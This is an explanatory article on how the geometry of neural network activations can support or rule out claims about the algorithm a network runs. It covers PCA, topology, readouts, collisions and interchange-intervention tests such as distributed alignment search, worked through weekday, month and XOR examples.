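# What the geometry of a neural network's representations can show about the algorithm it runs

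## What is a claim about a network's algorithm, and what is representation geometry?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple numerical operations. Its designers choose the operations and their order, and training then adjusts the numbers, called weights, that determine what each operation does. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to solve a task. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability look for that method inside the network, and they explain a behaviour by naming an algorithm they argue the network runs.

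*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight and every intermediate value in a network. The obstacle to understanding a network is therefore its complexity, not a lack of access. Plotted together, the intermediate values often form a recognisable figure, such as the days of the week on a circle or whole numbers along a spiral. Whether researchers can infer the algorithm from the figure depends on what they mean by "algorithm" and what the figure measures.

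### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The question "What day is four days after Monday?" becomes roughly one token per word, plus one for the question mark. A token's place in the sequence is called its token position. At every position, the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which is typically thousands of numbers long. The network's layers update this vector one after another.

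A layer has two parts. Attention carries information between positions: for each position it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from them, and adds the result to the residual stream. In this way something about "Monday" and something about "four" can reach the final position, where the network has to produce the next word. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a nonlinear function (for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by another matrix. The numbers in between are the MLP's neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer ℓ, apart from a rescaling step, as

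h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h is the residual stream. Both parts only ever add. The vector after any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have contributed so far. After the last layer the network compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the best matches get the highest probability.

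An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer and one token position for one input. Suppose a researcher asks the network 49 weekday questions, one for each combination of a starting day and an offset from one to seven, and records the activation at the same layer and token position each time. The result is 49 points in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### One function, three algorithms

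A function pairs inputs with outputs, and an algorithm is a series of steps that produces the pairing. For example, at least three different algorithms can work out that four days after Monday is Friday.

One algorithm is a table of 49 stored answers, one for each pair of a day and an offset. The entry for Monday and four is "Friday". A claim that a network uses such a table might be that attention has brought the day and the offset to the final position by layer 12, where MLP neurons respond to particular pairs and each adds the stored answer for its pair to the residual stream. (The layer number is invented.) The only intermediate variable is the pair, which has 49 possible values.

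Another is rotation around a circle of seven steps. Monday is at 0°, and each later day adds 360/7, or about 51.4°. "Four" becomes a turn of 205.7°, which leads from Monday to Friday. Saturday is at 257.1°, and the same turn leads past 360° to 102.9°, which is Wednesday, so the end of the week needs no special rule. The claim now has three intermediate variables: a starting angle held at the "Monday" position, a turn held at the "four" position, and a final angle at the last position after layer 12.

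The remaining method is ordinary addition followed by reduction to a weekday. With the days numbered from Monday = 1 to Sunday = 7, four days after Monday is 1 + 4 = 5, or Friday. For Saturday the sum is 6 + 4 = 10, and a later step subtracts 7 to get 3, or Wednesday. Under this claim, the final position holds a *sum* after layer 12, and some later layer, say 20, converts it into a day. The sum ranges from 2 to 14, so sums of 3 and 10 are different internal states, although both end in "Wednesday".

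The three weekday methods give the same 49 answers, so no test of the answers can tell them apart. In 1982 David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three questions about a system, which Boza sets out in *Marr's Levels of Analysis*: what it computes and why, what representation and algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts implement them. The weekday methods compute the same thing but use different algorithms.

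Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, make claims about algorithms precise by treating an algorithm as a causal model. The model consists of input, intermediate and output variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. The claim also needs an alignment, which assigns each variable a set of places in the network and a function that maps the activations there to the variable's value. Without an alignment, they warn, an interpretation can become a "just-so" story with no connection to the network's workings.

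*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example of an alignment. The algorithm takes four binary inputs, checks whether the first two agree and whether the last two agree, and then checks whether those two results agree. The network's first two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both units are zero when the first two inputs agree, and exactly one is positive when they differ. The alignment therefore maps the pair of units to "agree" whenever their values are equal. Neither unit alone represents this result. Four hidden units in the next layer match no variable in the algorithm, but the claim that the network runs the algorithm is still true, because such a claim may leave out detail as long as what remains has the right causes and effects. The standard test is the interchange intervention, in which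 a researcher replaces part of the network's activation on one input with the corresponding part from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Researchers hope claims about a network's algorithm will tell them what test scores cannot show. Barez and colleagues stress that two models can give identical answers even though one may use a sound method and the other a brittle shortcut. Researchers also hope to predict failures on untested inputs and to find which component to alter when a behaviour has to change.

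### Measuring the shape of activations

Representation geometry is the dimension, distances, angles, curvature and holes of a set of activations. These activations are points in a space that can have thousands of dimensions, too many to plot directly, so the usual first tool is principal component analysis (PCA). PCA moves the centre of the points to the origin, then finds the direction along which they spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction's share of the total spread is the variance it explains. If a few directions explain nearly all the variance, the centred points lie close to a low-dimensional subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin).

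Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied small networks that add two numbers and take the remainder on division by 59. For all 3,481 pairs of numbers, they recorded the values entering a group of neurons that share one frequency, then applied PCA to those values. In a network that begins by adding the vectors for the two numbers, two components explained more than 99% of the variance. In a network that places the two vectors side by side, four components explained about 25% each. This is because each number has a position on a circle, which takes up two dimensions. Adding two such positions gives a point in a flat disc, which also takes up two dimensions, while placing them side by side takes up four.

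A curve can have fewer dimensions than the smallest subspace that contains it. A circle is one-dimensional, because a single number (the angle) locates any point on it, but it needs a two-dimensional subspace. A helix is also one-dimensional but needs a three-dimensional subspace. PCA counts the dimensions of the subspace and cannot count those of the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) explains that when activations lie on a curve, the best direction for reading off a quantity changes along the curve, so reading it everywhere takes at least a two-dimensional subspace.

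As an example, the distances below are for three idealised arrangements of the seven weekdays, with the distance from Monday to Tuesday as the unit.

| Arrangement of the seven days | Dimensions after centring | Variance explained by each component | Monday to Thursday | Monday to Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced on a straight line | 1 | 100% | 3 | 6 |
| Evenly spaced on a circle | 2 | 50% | 2.25 | 1 |
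| Seven perpendicular directions of equal length | 6 | 16.7% | 1 | 1 |

Perpendicular directions represent the days as seven unrelated labels. The line keeps the days in order but puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, and only the circle places them next to each other. Researchers often compare angles as well as distances, usually using the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine for Monday and Tuesday is 0.62 on a circle centred at the origin, and 0 in the last row.

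Curvature is the rate at which a path changes direction. It is zero for a line and 1/r for a circle of radius r. When a path is curved, the average of two activations on it lies off the path. For example, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday on the circle of days is only about 0.22r from the centre, where no day is represented.

Distances and curvature change if one stretches the space, but holes do not. Betti numbers count them: β₀ is the number of separate pieces, β₁ the number of independent loops, and β₂ the number of enclosed voids. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues list the values (β₀, β₁, β₂) for three shapes that recur in work on modular addition:

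- a disc has (1, 0, 0), since it is one piece without a hole;
- a circle has (1, 1, 0);
- a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, has (1, 2, 1), with one loop around the ring, another around the tube, and the hollow inside the tube as its void.

*Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations* (2022) explains that these numbers stay the same under any continuous deformation that can also be continuously undone. For example, a dented, lopsided circle has the same numbers as a perfect one.

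Recorded activations are isolated points, which form no loops on their own. *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020) uses the standard method for this problem, persistent homology, which connects points within a chosen distance of each other, counts the holes in the result, and repeats the count as that distance increases. For example, seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 form a loop when the distance reaches 0.87 and neighbours connect. If we fill in every triangle whose corners are all connected, the loop lasts until the distance reaches 1.95, when every point connects to every other. A loop that lasts over such a wide range of distances suggests a real feature of the shape, while a brief one may be an accident of sampling.

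### Directions and curves

Much of the field began from one expectation about what these measurements would find. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit its present popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, though the idea draws on older findings about word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman". In symbols, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

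h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

and one measures the strength of a feature by projecting h onto its direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation with large projections onto directions for "tallness", "pyramid", "peak" and perhaps "Matterhorn", all at once.

The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features, and the weak form covers only some. Counterexamples now contradict the strong form. Lee and colleagues list circles for weekdays and months in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, spirals for numbers in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and concentric shells for token position in a recurrent network, an older design that processes its input step by step. These examples don't contradict the weak form, but Lee and colleagues object that hardly anything could, because its defenders can always reply that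 a curved feature is not one of those it covers. A later view keeps the idea of a sum but no longer requires every feature to be straight. In *How to track your tangent space* (2026), an activation is a sum of points taken from many nearly perpendicular shapes, some of them straight rays and others curved.

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about shape, such as "the network represents this feature linearly", is testable only once we specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. Their best example is a network that Nanda and colleagues studied, trained on move records of the board game Othello. A linear probe, a classifier that uses only a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, recovered whether a piece was black or white with 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the researchers probed instead for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to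 the opponent. The code had looked nonlinear because the first feature was badly chosen.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is available at that point in the network. It doesn't show that later layers use the information to produce the output, which a claim about the algorithm would require.

### From an algorithm to a shape and back

Once we specify how a network encodes each variable, a claim about its algorithm predicts the shape of its representations. For example, "four days after Monday" and "eleven days after Monday" are both Friday. If the network computes the day by rotation, the final angle is the same for both, so the two activations should coincide in the subspace that supposedly holds this angle. If it uses ordinary addition, the sums are 5 and 12, so the activations should lie apart in the subspace for the sum.

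If a researcher finds that the activations for the two questions differ in the subspace specified in the rotation claim, the claim is false as stated. Its defender can still propose that the rotation happens in another layer or subspace, but that is a new claim with a new prediction to check. If the activations coincide, the rotation claim has passed a test it could have failed, but so has any rival claim that predicts the same result. The network could be using a table that stores "Friday" for both questions, or it could be using addition, if it has already reduced the sum to a weekday by that layer.

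Probability theory puts a number on how much such a success is worth. For two algorithms A and B and an observed shape S,

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A) / P(B) × P(S | A) / P(S | B).

The shape shifts the odds between A and B only through the last ratio, which compares how strongly we would expect that shape under each algorithm. For example, a circle of weekdays at the word "Monday" does little by itself to favour rotation. Rotation needs a circle, but a stored table works with any seven distinguishable points, and addition can start from a circle if a later step converts each day into a number. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found this combination of a circle and addition in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, which holds its weekdays on a circle and adds them as ordinary numbers.

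## Which algorithms can geometry rule out by logic alone?

A network cannot be running an algorithm if any step of that algorithm requires something the activations make impossible. Proofs of this are short, but each relies on premises about the part of the network that uses the activations. In a real transformer, those premises are usually the weakest part of the proof.

### Two inputs, one activation

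A collision occurs when two different inputs produce exactly the same activation at some place in the network. Any later computation that uses only this activation must give the same result for both inputs. If h(x) is the activation for input x, then h(x) = h(x′) implies g(h(x)) = g(h(x′)) for every function g.

For example, suppose a network holds only the sum of two bits, a and b, at the final position. The last column gives the exclusive or (XOR) of the bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

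| a | b | Sum | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The inputs (a, b) = (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same sum, so no later step that reads only the sum can recover a. This rules out any algorithm whose later steps need a on its own, such as one that later computes a − b.

It doesn't rule out XOR, because the two colliding inputs have the same XOR. Whether the network can get XOR from the sum depends on the readout, the operation by which a later part of the network uses an activation. A single threshold can't do it: it cuts the line of sums at one point, and XOR needs the sum 1 on one side of the cut and both 0 and 2 on the other. Two MLP neurons can. If ReLU(z) is z for positive z and zero otherwise, then

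ReLU(s) − 2 · ReLU(s − 1)

equals 0, 1 and 0 for s = 0, 1 and 2. Anyone who sees three points on a line and concludes that the network cannot compute XOR from them has assumed a linear readout without saying so.

### Which points a readout can pick out

A threshold readout outputs "yes" when a weighted sum w·x exceeds some number t. It can pick out one activation from a finite set exactly when that activation is a corner of the set's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points (in a plane, the area inside a rubber band stretched around them). A point that is not a corner is a weighted average of the others, so its value of w·x is the same weighted average of their values and cannot exceed them all. A flat cut can always separate a corner from the other points.

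Each of the seven weekdays on a circle is a corner, so seven thresholds can recognise them, one for each day. No single threshold could recognise an eighth activation at the centre of the circle, just as none can recognise the sum 1 in the two-bit example.

The output layer of a language model works differently: it picks the option with the highest score, an operation called argmax. For activations x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, give option i the weights wᵢ = xᵢ and the bias (a constant added to the score) bᵢ = −|xᵢ|²/2. Its score for an activation x is

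xᵢ·x − |xᵢ|²/2 = |x|²/2 − |x − xᵢ|²/2.

The term |x|²/2 is the same for every option, so the highest score goes to the option whose xᵢ is nearest to x. Every activation is nearest to itself, so this readout separates any set of distinct points, including a point at the centre of a circle. For the sum s of two bits, the scores of the options "0", "1" and "2" are 0, s − ½ and 2s − 2. At s = 1 the middle option wins because it scores ½ and the others score 0. This requires all three options, because an argmax between just "XOR is 0" and "XOR is 1" compares two weighted sums, which is equivalent to a single threshold on their difference.

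Without biases, an option whose weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the other options' weight vectors never gets the highest score, whatever the activation, but biases can change this. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public language and translation models for tokens that the output layer could never rank first, accounting for biases where a model had them. They found such tokens in 13 models, all of them translation models, and the tokens were mostly rare and noisy.

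Biases become unnecessary if all the activations have the same length, because −|xᵢ|²/2 is then the same for every option. Equal lengths also make every activation a corner, since no point on a sphere is an average of other points on it. Transformers rescale their activations before each attention layer, and Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) studied how this affects attention, which compares one vector with the activation at each position, in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*. In a small language model with eight-dimensional activations, between 32% and 51% of the activations in each layer could never receive the most attention when the model was trained without the rescaling, compared with none when it was trained with it. They expect the effect to be weaker in large models, since in many dimensions a point seldom lies inside the hull of the others.

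### Do transformers force features into linear subspaces?

How many algorithms a shape rules out thus depends on which readouts a transformer uses. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture leads features to lie in linear subspaces. They assume that each layer adds its output to the residual stream, that all positions share the same weights, and that information moves through linear parts, namely the output layer and the part of attention that copies content between positions. They then consider a feature whose value can be recovered in several contexts by the same linear readout, with direction w. When the feature has the same value in two contexts, their representations must agree along w but may differ in any direction perpendicular to it. The information about the feature therefore lies in the same subspace in every context.

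This follows, but the definition of the feature already includes the linear readout, so the theorem can't show that a network's features are linearly readable. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that it may not cover features used nonlinearly, such as those that determine which positions receive attention. It also doesn't cover XOR in the two-bit example, which an MLP can compute from the sum although no linear readout can.

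An appendix contains the stronger claim that if linear readouts can tell K values apart, the K points must be affinely independent, meaning that none lies in the flat space through the others. This would take K − 1 dimensions. The circle of weekdays is a counterexample, because a threshold on a linear readout can pick out each of the seven days even though they span two dimensions, not six.

They trained a two-layer transformer to divide modulo 97, with a nonlinear MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%, and the vectors for the numbers formed no circle. The probe's failure therefore did not show that the activations lacked the answer. In other runs, the vectors did form a circle, and the probe also succeeded.

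Even features that a network stores as directions may be hard to read linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider m features of which at most k are active at once, where the activation is the sum of the active features' directions. On the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough if the readout may be nonlinear, but a linear readout needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k). Doubling k roughly doubles the first requirement and nearly quadruples the second. Adding a bias and an activation function to each linear readout hardly lowers the second requirement.

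Garg and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from the angles between features. Suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), which gives them a cosine of 0.6. A readout with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and one with weights (0, 1.25) gives the reverse. Overlapping directions therefore do not rule out an algorithm that reads the two features without interference. Avoiding interference requires each feature's readout to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions.

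### Dimension and holes

A linear map cannot raise dimension, so it sends activations that lie in a plane to a plane, a line or a point. Attention is linear as long as the attention weights stay fixed. Suppose a researcher finds the seven days of the week on a circle at one position and, at another, as seven perpendicular directions, which fill six dimensions. Attention with fixed weights cannot have produced the second arrangement from the circle alone.

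An MLP can turn a one-dimensional representation into a two-dimensional one. In the XOR example, two neurons map the sums 0, 1 and 2 to the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), which form a triangle. A single linear threshold can then separate the middle point from the other two.

A related limit concerns how many dimensions a readout needs, and it depends heavily on how much noise the readout has to tolerate. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied search systems that represent documents and queries as vectors of length 1 and rank documents by their dot product with the query. If some query must retrieve each possible set of k out of n documents, with a score gap of at least 2γ to all the others, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

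C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The reason is room. Queries for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and only so many points fit on a sphere at that spacing. For a million documents, sets of 100 and a gap of 0.2, the system needs at least 425 dimensions.

Without a required gap, the limit is much lower. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) cites an older theorem that 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough, however many documents there are. That is 201 dimensions in this example, so most of the exclusion comes from requiring a gap.

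A representation may be possible even if training fails to find it. When Weller and colleagues let gradient descent place the vectors freely, it needed more than 18 dimensions for 100 documents and sets of two, though five are enough in principle. Bangachev and colleagues used a different training objective and succeeded in far fewer dimensions than the first objective allowed.

A topological argument also covers nonlinear maps, provided they are continuous, as an MLP is. No continuous one-to-one map sends a torus into a plane. A torus has no edge, so its image under such a map would have none either. The only region of the plane without an edge is the whole plane, but the image of a torus is always bounded. If a network represents two numbers as angles on two separate circles, the pairs of angles form a torus, so any later representation in a plane must send some different pairs to the same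 point, as the flat disc in some modular addition networks does.

The torus theorem applies to the whole surface, but a network with finitely many inputs uses only isolated points on it. The 3,481 pairs of numbers from 0 to 58 fit on a line without any collision if (a, b) goes to 59a + b. Using fewer dimensions does force the points closer together if they must stay within the same distance of the centre. With two circles of radius 1, one for each number, every pair lies √2 from the centre and neighbouring pairs are 0.106 apart. In a flat disc of radius √2, any arrangement puts at least two pairs within 0.049 of each other. The theorem therefore counts against a particular algorithm only when combined with a claim about how small a difference the network's next step can detect.

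### Parity and voting by similarity

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, built a task on which interpolation, or predicting each new case from its similarity to training examples, provably fails. Some critics hold that language models only interpolate. In the task, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. A cell's new value is the parity of its left neighbour, its own value and its right neighbour, so it is 1 when an odd number of these three bits are 1. Gray left the correct output for one of the eight possible three-bit patterns out of the training signal wherever that pattern occurred. The network could learn this output only indirectly, because a wrong guess there led to errors in later predictions that were included in the training signal.

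The proof starts from the shape of the network's starting vectors. The transformer represents each cell as a vector for its value plus a vector for its position. Put the vectors for three neighbouring cells side by side, and a change in any one bit moves the result by the same distance, with each bit moving it in a direction perpendicular to the other two. The eight patterns are therefore the corners of a cube. Measured from the hidden pattern in units of the cube's side, the other seven lie at these distances:

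| Distance | Patterns | Bits that differ | Parity compared with the hidden pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | opposite |
| √2 | 3 | 2 | same |
| √3 | 1 | 3 | opposite |

Now let every known pattern vote for its own label with a weight w(d) that is never negative and never grows with distance. Counting votes for the correct label as positive, the total is

−3w(1) + 3w(√2) − w(√3).

Because w(√2) is at most w(1), the first two terms add up to zero or less, and the third is also zero or less. The vote is therefore wrong, unless w(1) = w(√2) and w(√3) = 0, in which case it is tied. With weights of 1/d, for example, the total is −3 + 2.12 − 0.58 = −1.46.

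Gray's two-layer transformers nevertheless found the hidden output in some runs. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all on two of the eight patterns. For the other six patterns, Gray used 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. The networks that succeeded cannot have been voting by similarity on the cube. Logic rules this out only when the shape and the correct answers are taken together, because a network that got the hidden pattern wrong could have been voting.

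The exclusion applies only while the vectors form a cube. As long as each cell's vector is a value vector plus a position vector, training can shift, turn or resize the cube but can't bend it. Once the layers mix positions nonlinearly, patterns with the same parity can end up close together. In networks that had fully recovered the hidden output, a linear probe for parity scored 51.6% on the starting vectors, 56.8% after the first layer and 98.4% after the second. Nearest-neighbour voting scored 0% on the three cells' starting vectors but 72 to 100% on their final activations. Gray's proof therefore doesn't rule out that the network votes by similarity after its second layer.

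### Exact collisions almost never happen

The premise that two activations are equal almost never holds exactly in a transformer. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one, different prompts produce different activations at the last token position. They assume that the initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, that the functions inside the network are analytic (a strong form of smoothness), and that training takes a finite number of gradient steps.

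For any two different prompts, the squared distance between the activations is then an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by giving weights for which the distance is not zero, and they show that the probability in the second case remains zero after gradient steps. Exceptions require deliberate choices, such as giving two tokens the same starting vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that single components of a transformer do map some different vectors to the same output. However, actual prompts produce only a tiny fraction of the vectors that a component could receive.

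Tests agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two activations within 0.000001 of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They also reconstructed 100 prompts without error from the activations at all positions in one layer of GPT-2 Small.

If a real transformer held the sum of two bits at its final position, the full activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0) would almost surely still differ a little. The collision argument therefore needs a tolerance to be useful. Suppose a readout magnifies distances by a factor of at most L. Two activations ε apart then give outputs at most Lε apart. If ε is 0.001 and the outputs have to differ by 1, L must be at least 1,000, and such a readout would magnify noise in the activation just as much. A researcher who wants to exclude an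 algorithm this way has to give evidence about L or the noise. The readout may also not be continuous. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) notes that a discontinuous code, such as a list of the largest values with their index numbers, can compress more than a linear one but may break completely after a slight error.

Computers store activations with limited precision, so rounding also sets a tolerance. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. They prove that the activations at the last position get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, provided that information about position fades with distance. In Google's Gemma 7B, the activations for two strings of ones, one a digit longer than the other, were nearly indistinguishable at machine precision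 after about 50 digits. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the activations apart.

The two theorems are compatible because the distance is never exactly zero but can be too small for the hardware to store. When that happens at the last position of the last layer, the network cannot give the two strings different answers, so it cannot be running any algorithm that counts the ones correctly in both.

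### Information can take another route

The collision argument also assumes that the later computation reads from only one place, but later layers in a transformer can read from many. The final position may hold only a + b while the position of the first bit still holds a, and an attention head in a later layer can copy it from there. Or another head may already have copied a to the final position, in a different subspace from the sum. A researcher who looked only at the direction encoding the sum would then wrongly conclude that a was gone. Anything an earlier layer adds to the residual stream also stays there until a later layer cancels it.

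The assumption that no information bypasses the activations being studied is safe if they include all positions in a layer, since everything a transformer computes after that layer depends on them. If two inputs collided there, meaning they produced identical activations at every position, all later computation would be the same for both. But by Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, such collisions almost never occur. They can be common in a small subspace, but then the researcher has to show that nothing outside the subspace supplies the missing information. This requires an experiment that changes the activations in the subspace, or everything outside it, and measures the effect on the output, because the geometry inside the subspace cannot show what the rest of the network supplies.

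## How is an algorithm claim tested by intervening on a subspace?

A network can encode a variable without using it, even when a probe can read that variable perfectly. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a small network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. A probe can recover x without error from either the first or the third unit, but the output depends only on the third. Because the two units have the same geometry, a researcher has to change each one and watch the output to find out which matters.

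### A month question by hand

A researcher might claim that a language model answers "What is two months after April?" by addition. The causal model for this algorithm adds a start month m and an offset d, then converts the sum into a month. To test where the network represents m, the researcher picks a layer, a token position and a k-dimensional subspace. The columns of a matrix R are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and Rᵀh gives the coordinates of an activation h within it.

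The researcher runs the network on an original prompt, "two months after April", and on a source prompt, "six months after October". This gives the activations h_o and h_c. The interchange intervention, or patch, replaces h_o with

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

and lets the remaining layers run. Inside the subspace, h now has the source's coordinates. Outside it, nothing has changed.

For example, suppose two neurons encode m along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and d along (−0.8, 0.6). "Two months after April" gives h_o = (0.8, 4.4), and "six months after October" gives h_c = (1.2, 11.6). With R = (0.6, 0.8), their coordinates along R are 4 and 10, so the patch adds 6 × (0.6, 0.8) to h_o and produces (4.4, 9.2), which is the activation for "two months after October". Copying only the first neuron's value from h_c would have given (1.2, 4.4), which still has a start month of about 4, because the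 month is encoded across both neurons.

The prediction depends on which variable the subspace supposedly holds:

| Variable in the subspace | Value from the source prompt | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start month | October | December |
| Offset | six | October |
| Sum | 16 | April |
| None that matters | – | June |

Feucht and colleagues use this pair of prompts to illustrate the test for the start month, which succeeds if the model answers "December".

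Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such patches after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Twelve months and twelve offsets make 144 prompts and 20,736 ordered pairs, so 18,000 matches would be an IIA of 87%. A patch with no effect still scores about 8%, because in one pair out of twelve the prompts share a start month and the algorithm predicts no change. In a task with two equally common answers, such a patch scores about 50%.

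### Training the subspace

Researchers rarely know R in advance. Earlier tests searched for groups of whole neurons to copy, which fails when variables share neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the subspace by gradient descent. Each training example consists of an original input, a source input and the answer the algorithm predicts after the exchange. DAS applies the patch, measures the probability the network assigns to the predicted answer, and adjusts R to raise that probability while keeping the network's weights fixed.

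One test of DAS used a small network that solves the equality task from the earlier four-input example, (w = x) = (y = z), with arbitrary objects in place of binary inputs. For the algorithm that first computes w = x and y = z, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. A rival algorithm that stores only the identity of w until the final step would also solve the task, but its IIA did not exceed 0.55 in any layer.

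The researcher also has to choose k. If k is too small, the subspace can't hold the whole variable. In one version of the equality network, IIA rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and then 1.00 as the subspace grew. If k is too large, the patch also copies other variables. In the extreme case, the subspace is the whole activation, so h equals h_c, and the month question yields "April" instead of "December" if everything the later layers need is at that position. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version of DAS that learns the subspace's size together with its direction.

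### What a high or low score means

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect IIA for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network. In practice, researchers test only a sample of prompts at chosen places. A high score supports the claim that, on prompts like those tested, the subspace controls the output as the variable would.

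A subspace can have a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a variable even if the network hasn't computed that variable yet. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an older language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace in layer 9 had an IIA of 1.00 for whether the first word entails the second. But part of that subspace held the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace that seemed to represent the relation between the words actually stored the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The same search in the equality network gave an IIA of 0.50 to 0.51, so that network had computed "equal" or "not equal".

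A high IIA also doesn't show what shape the variable has, because the patch copies the source's coordinates whether the twelve months lie on a circle, on a line or in no order. To test the shape, a researcher has to move activations along it and check whether the output changes accordingly.

Low scores are harder to interpret, because the test may have missed the place where the model represents the variable. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, ran DAS on the language model GPT-2 Small with sentences that mention Mary and John, repeat John as the giver, and leave out the recipient, so the model should answer "Mary". One variable in the claimed algorithm is whether the repeated name came first or second. A one-dimensional subspace for this variable reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and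 48% in that layer's attention output, but 0% in each of the layer's attention heads alone. Someone who tested only single heads would have rejected the claim, even though it has support when the heads' outputs are combined.

A search can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong place, the wrong k or the wrong algorithm, or because gradient descent missed a subspace that exists. Failure is evidence against the algorithm only after a wide search, and it is stronger evidence if a variable from a rival algorithm scores well at the same place.

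### The subspace illusion

A high score can also be misleading. In the copying network, the first unit varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The second unit affects the output with a weight of 2 but is always 0. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction disconnected and the second's dormant. Neither carries x to the output, but a direction that mixes them can pass the test.

Let the original input be 1 and the source input 5. The first two units are (1, 0) and (5, 0), so they differ by (4, 0). A direction at angle φ to the first unit is (cos φ, sin φ), and the difference has length 4 cos φ along it. The patch therefore adds

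4 cos φ · (cos φ, sin φ).

This moves the second unit from 0 to 4 cos φ sin φ = 2 sin 2φ and raises the output by 4 sin 2φ. When φ is 0° or 90°, the output stays the same. At 45°, the two units become (3, 2) and the output rises by 4. The third unit still contributes 1, so the network outputs 5, as it would if the 45° direction held x. Patching both units completely gives (5, 0) and leaves the output unchanged.

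The patch uses the variation in the first unit to switch on the second unit, which no input switches on. DAS searches for directions whose patches produce the predicted output, so it can find this direction.

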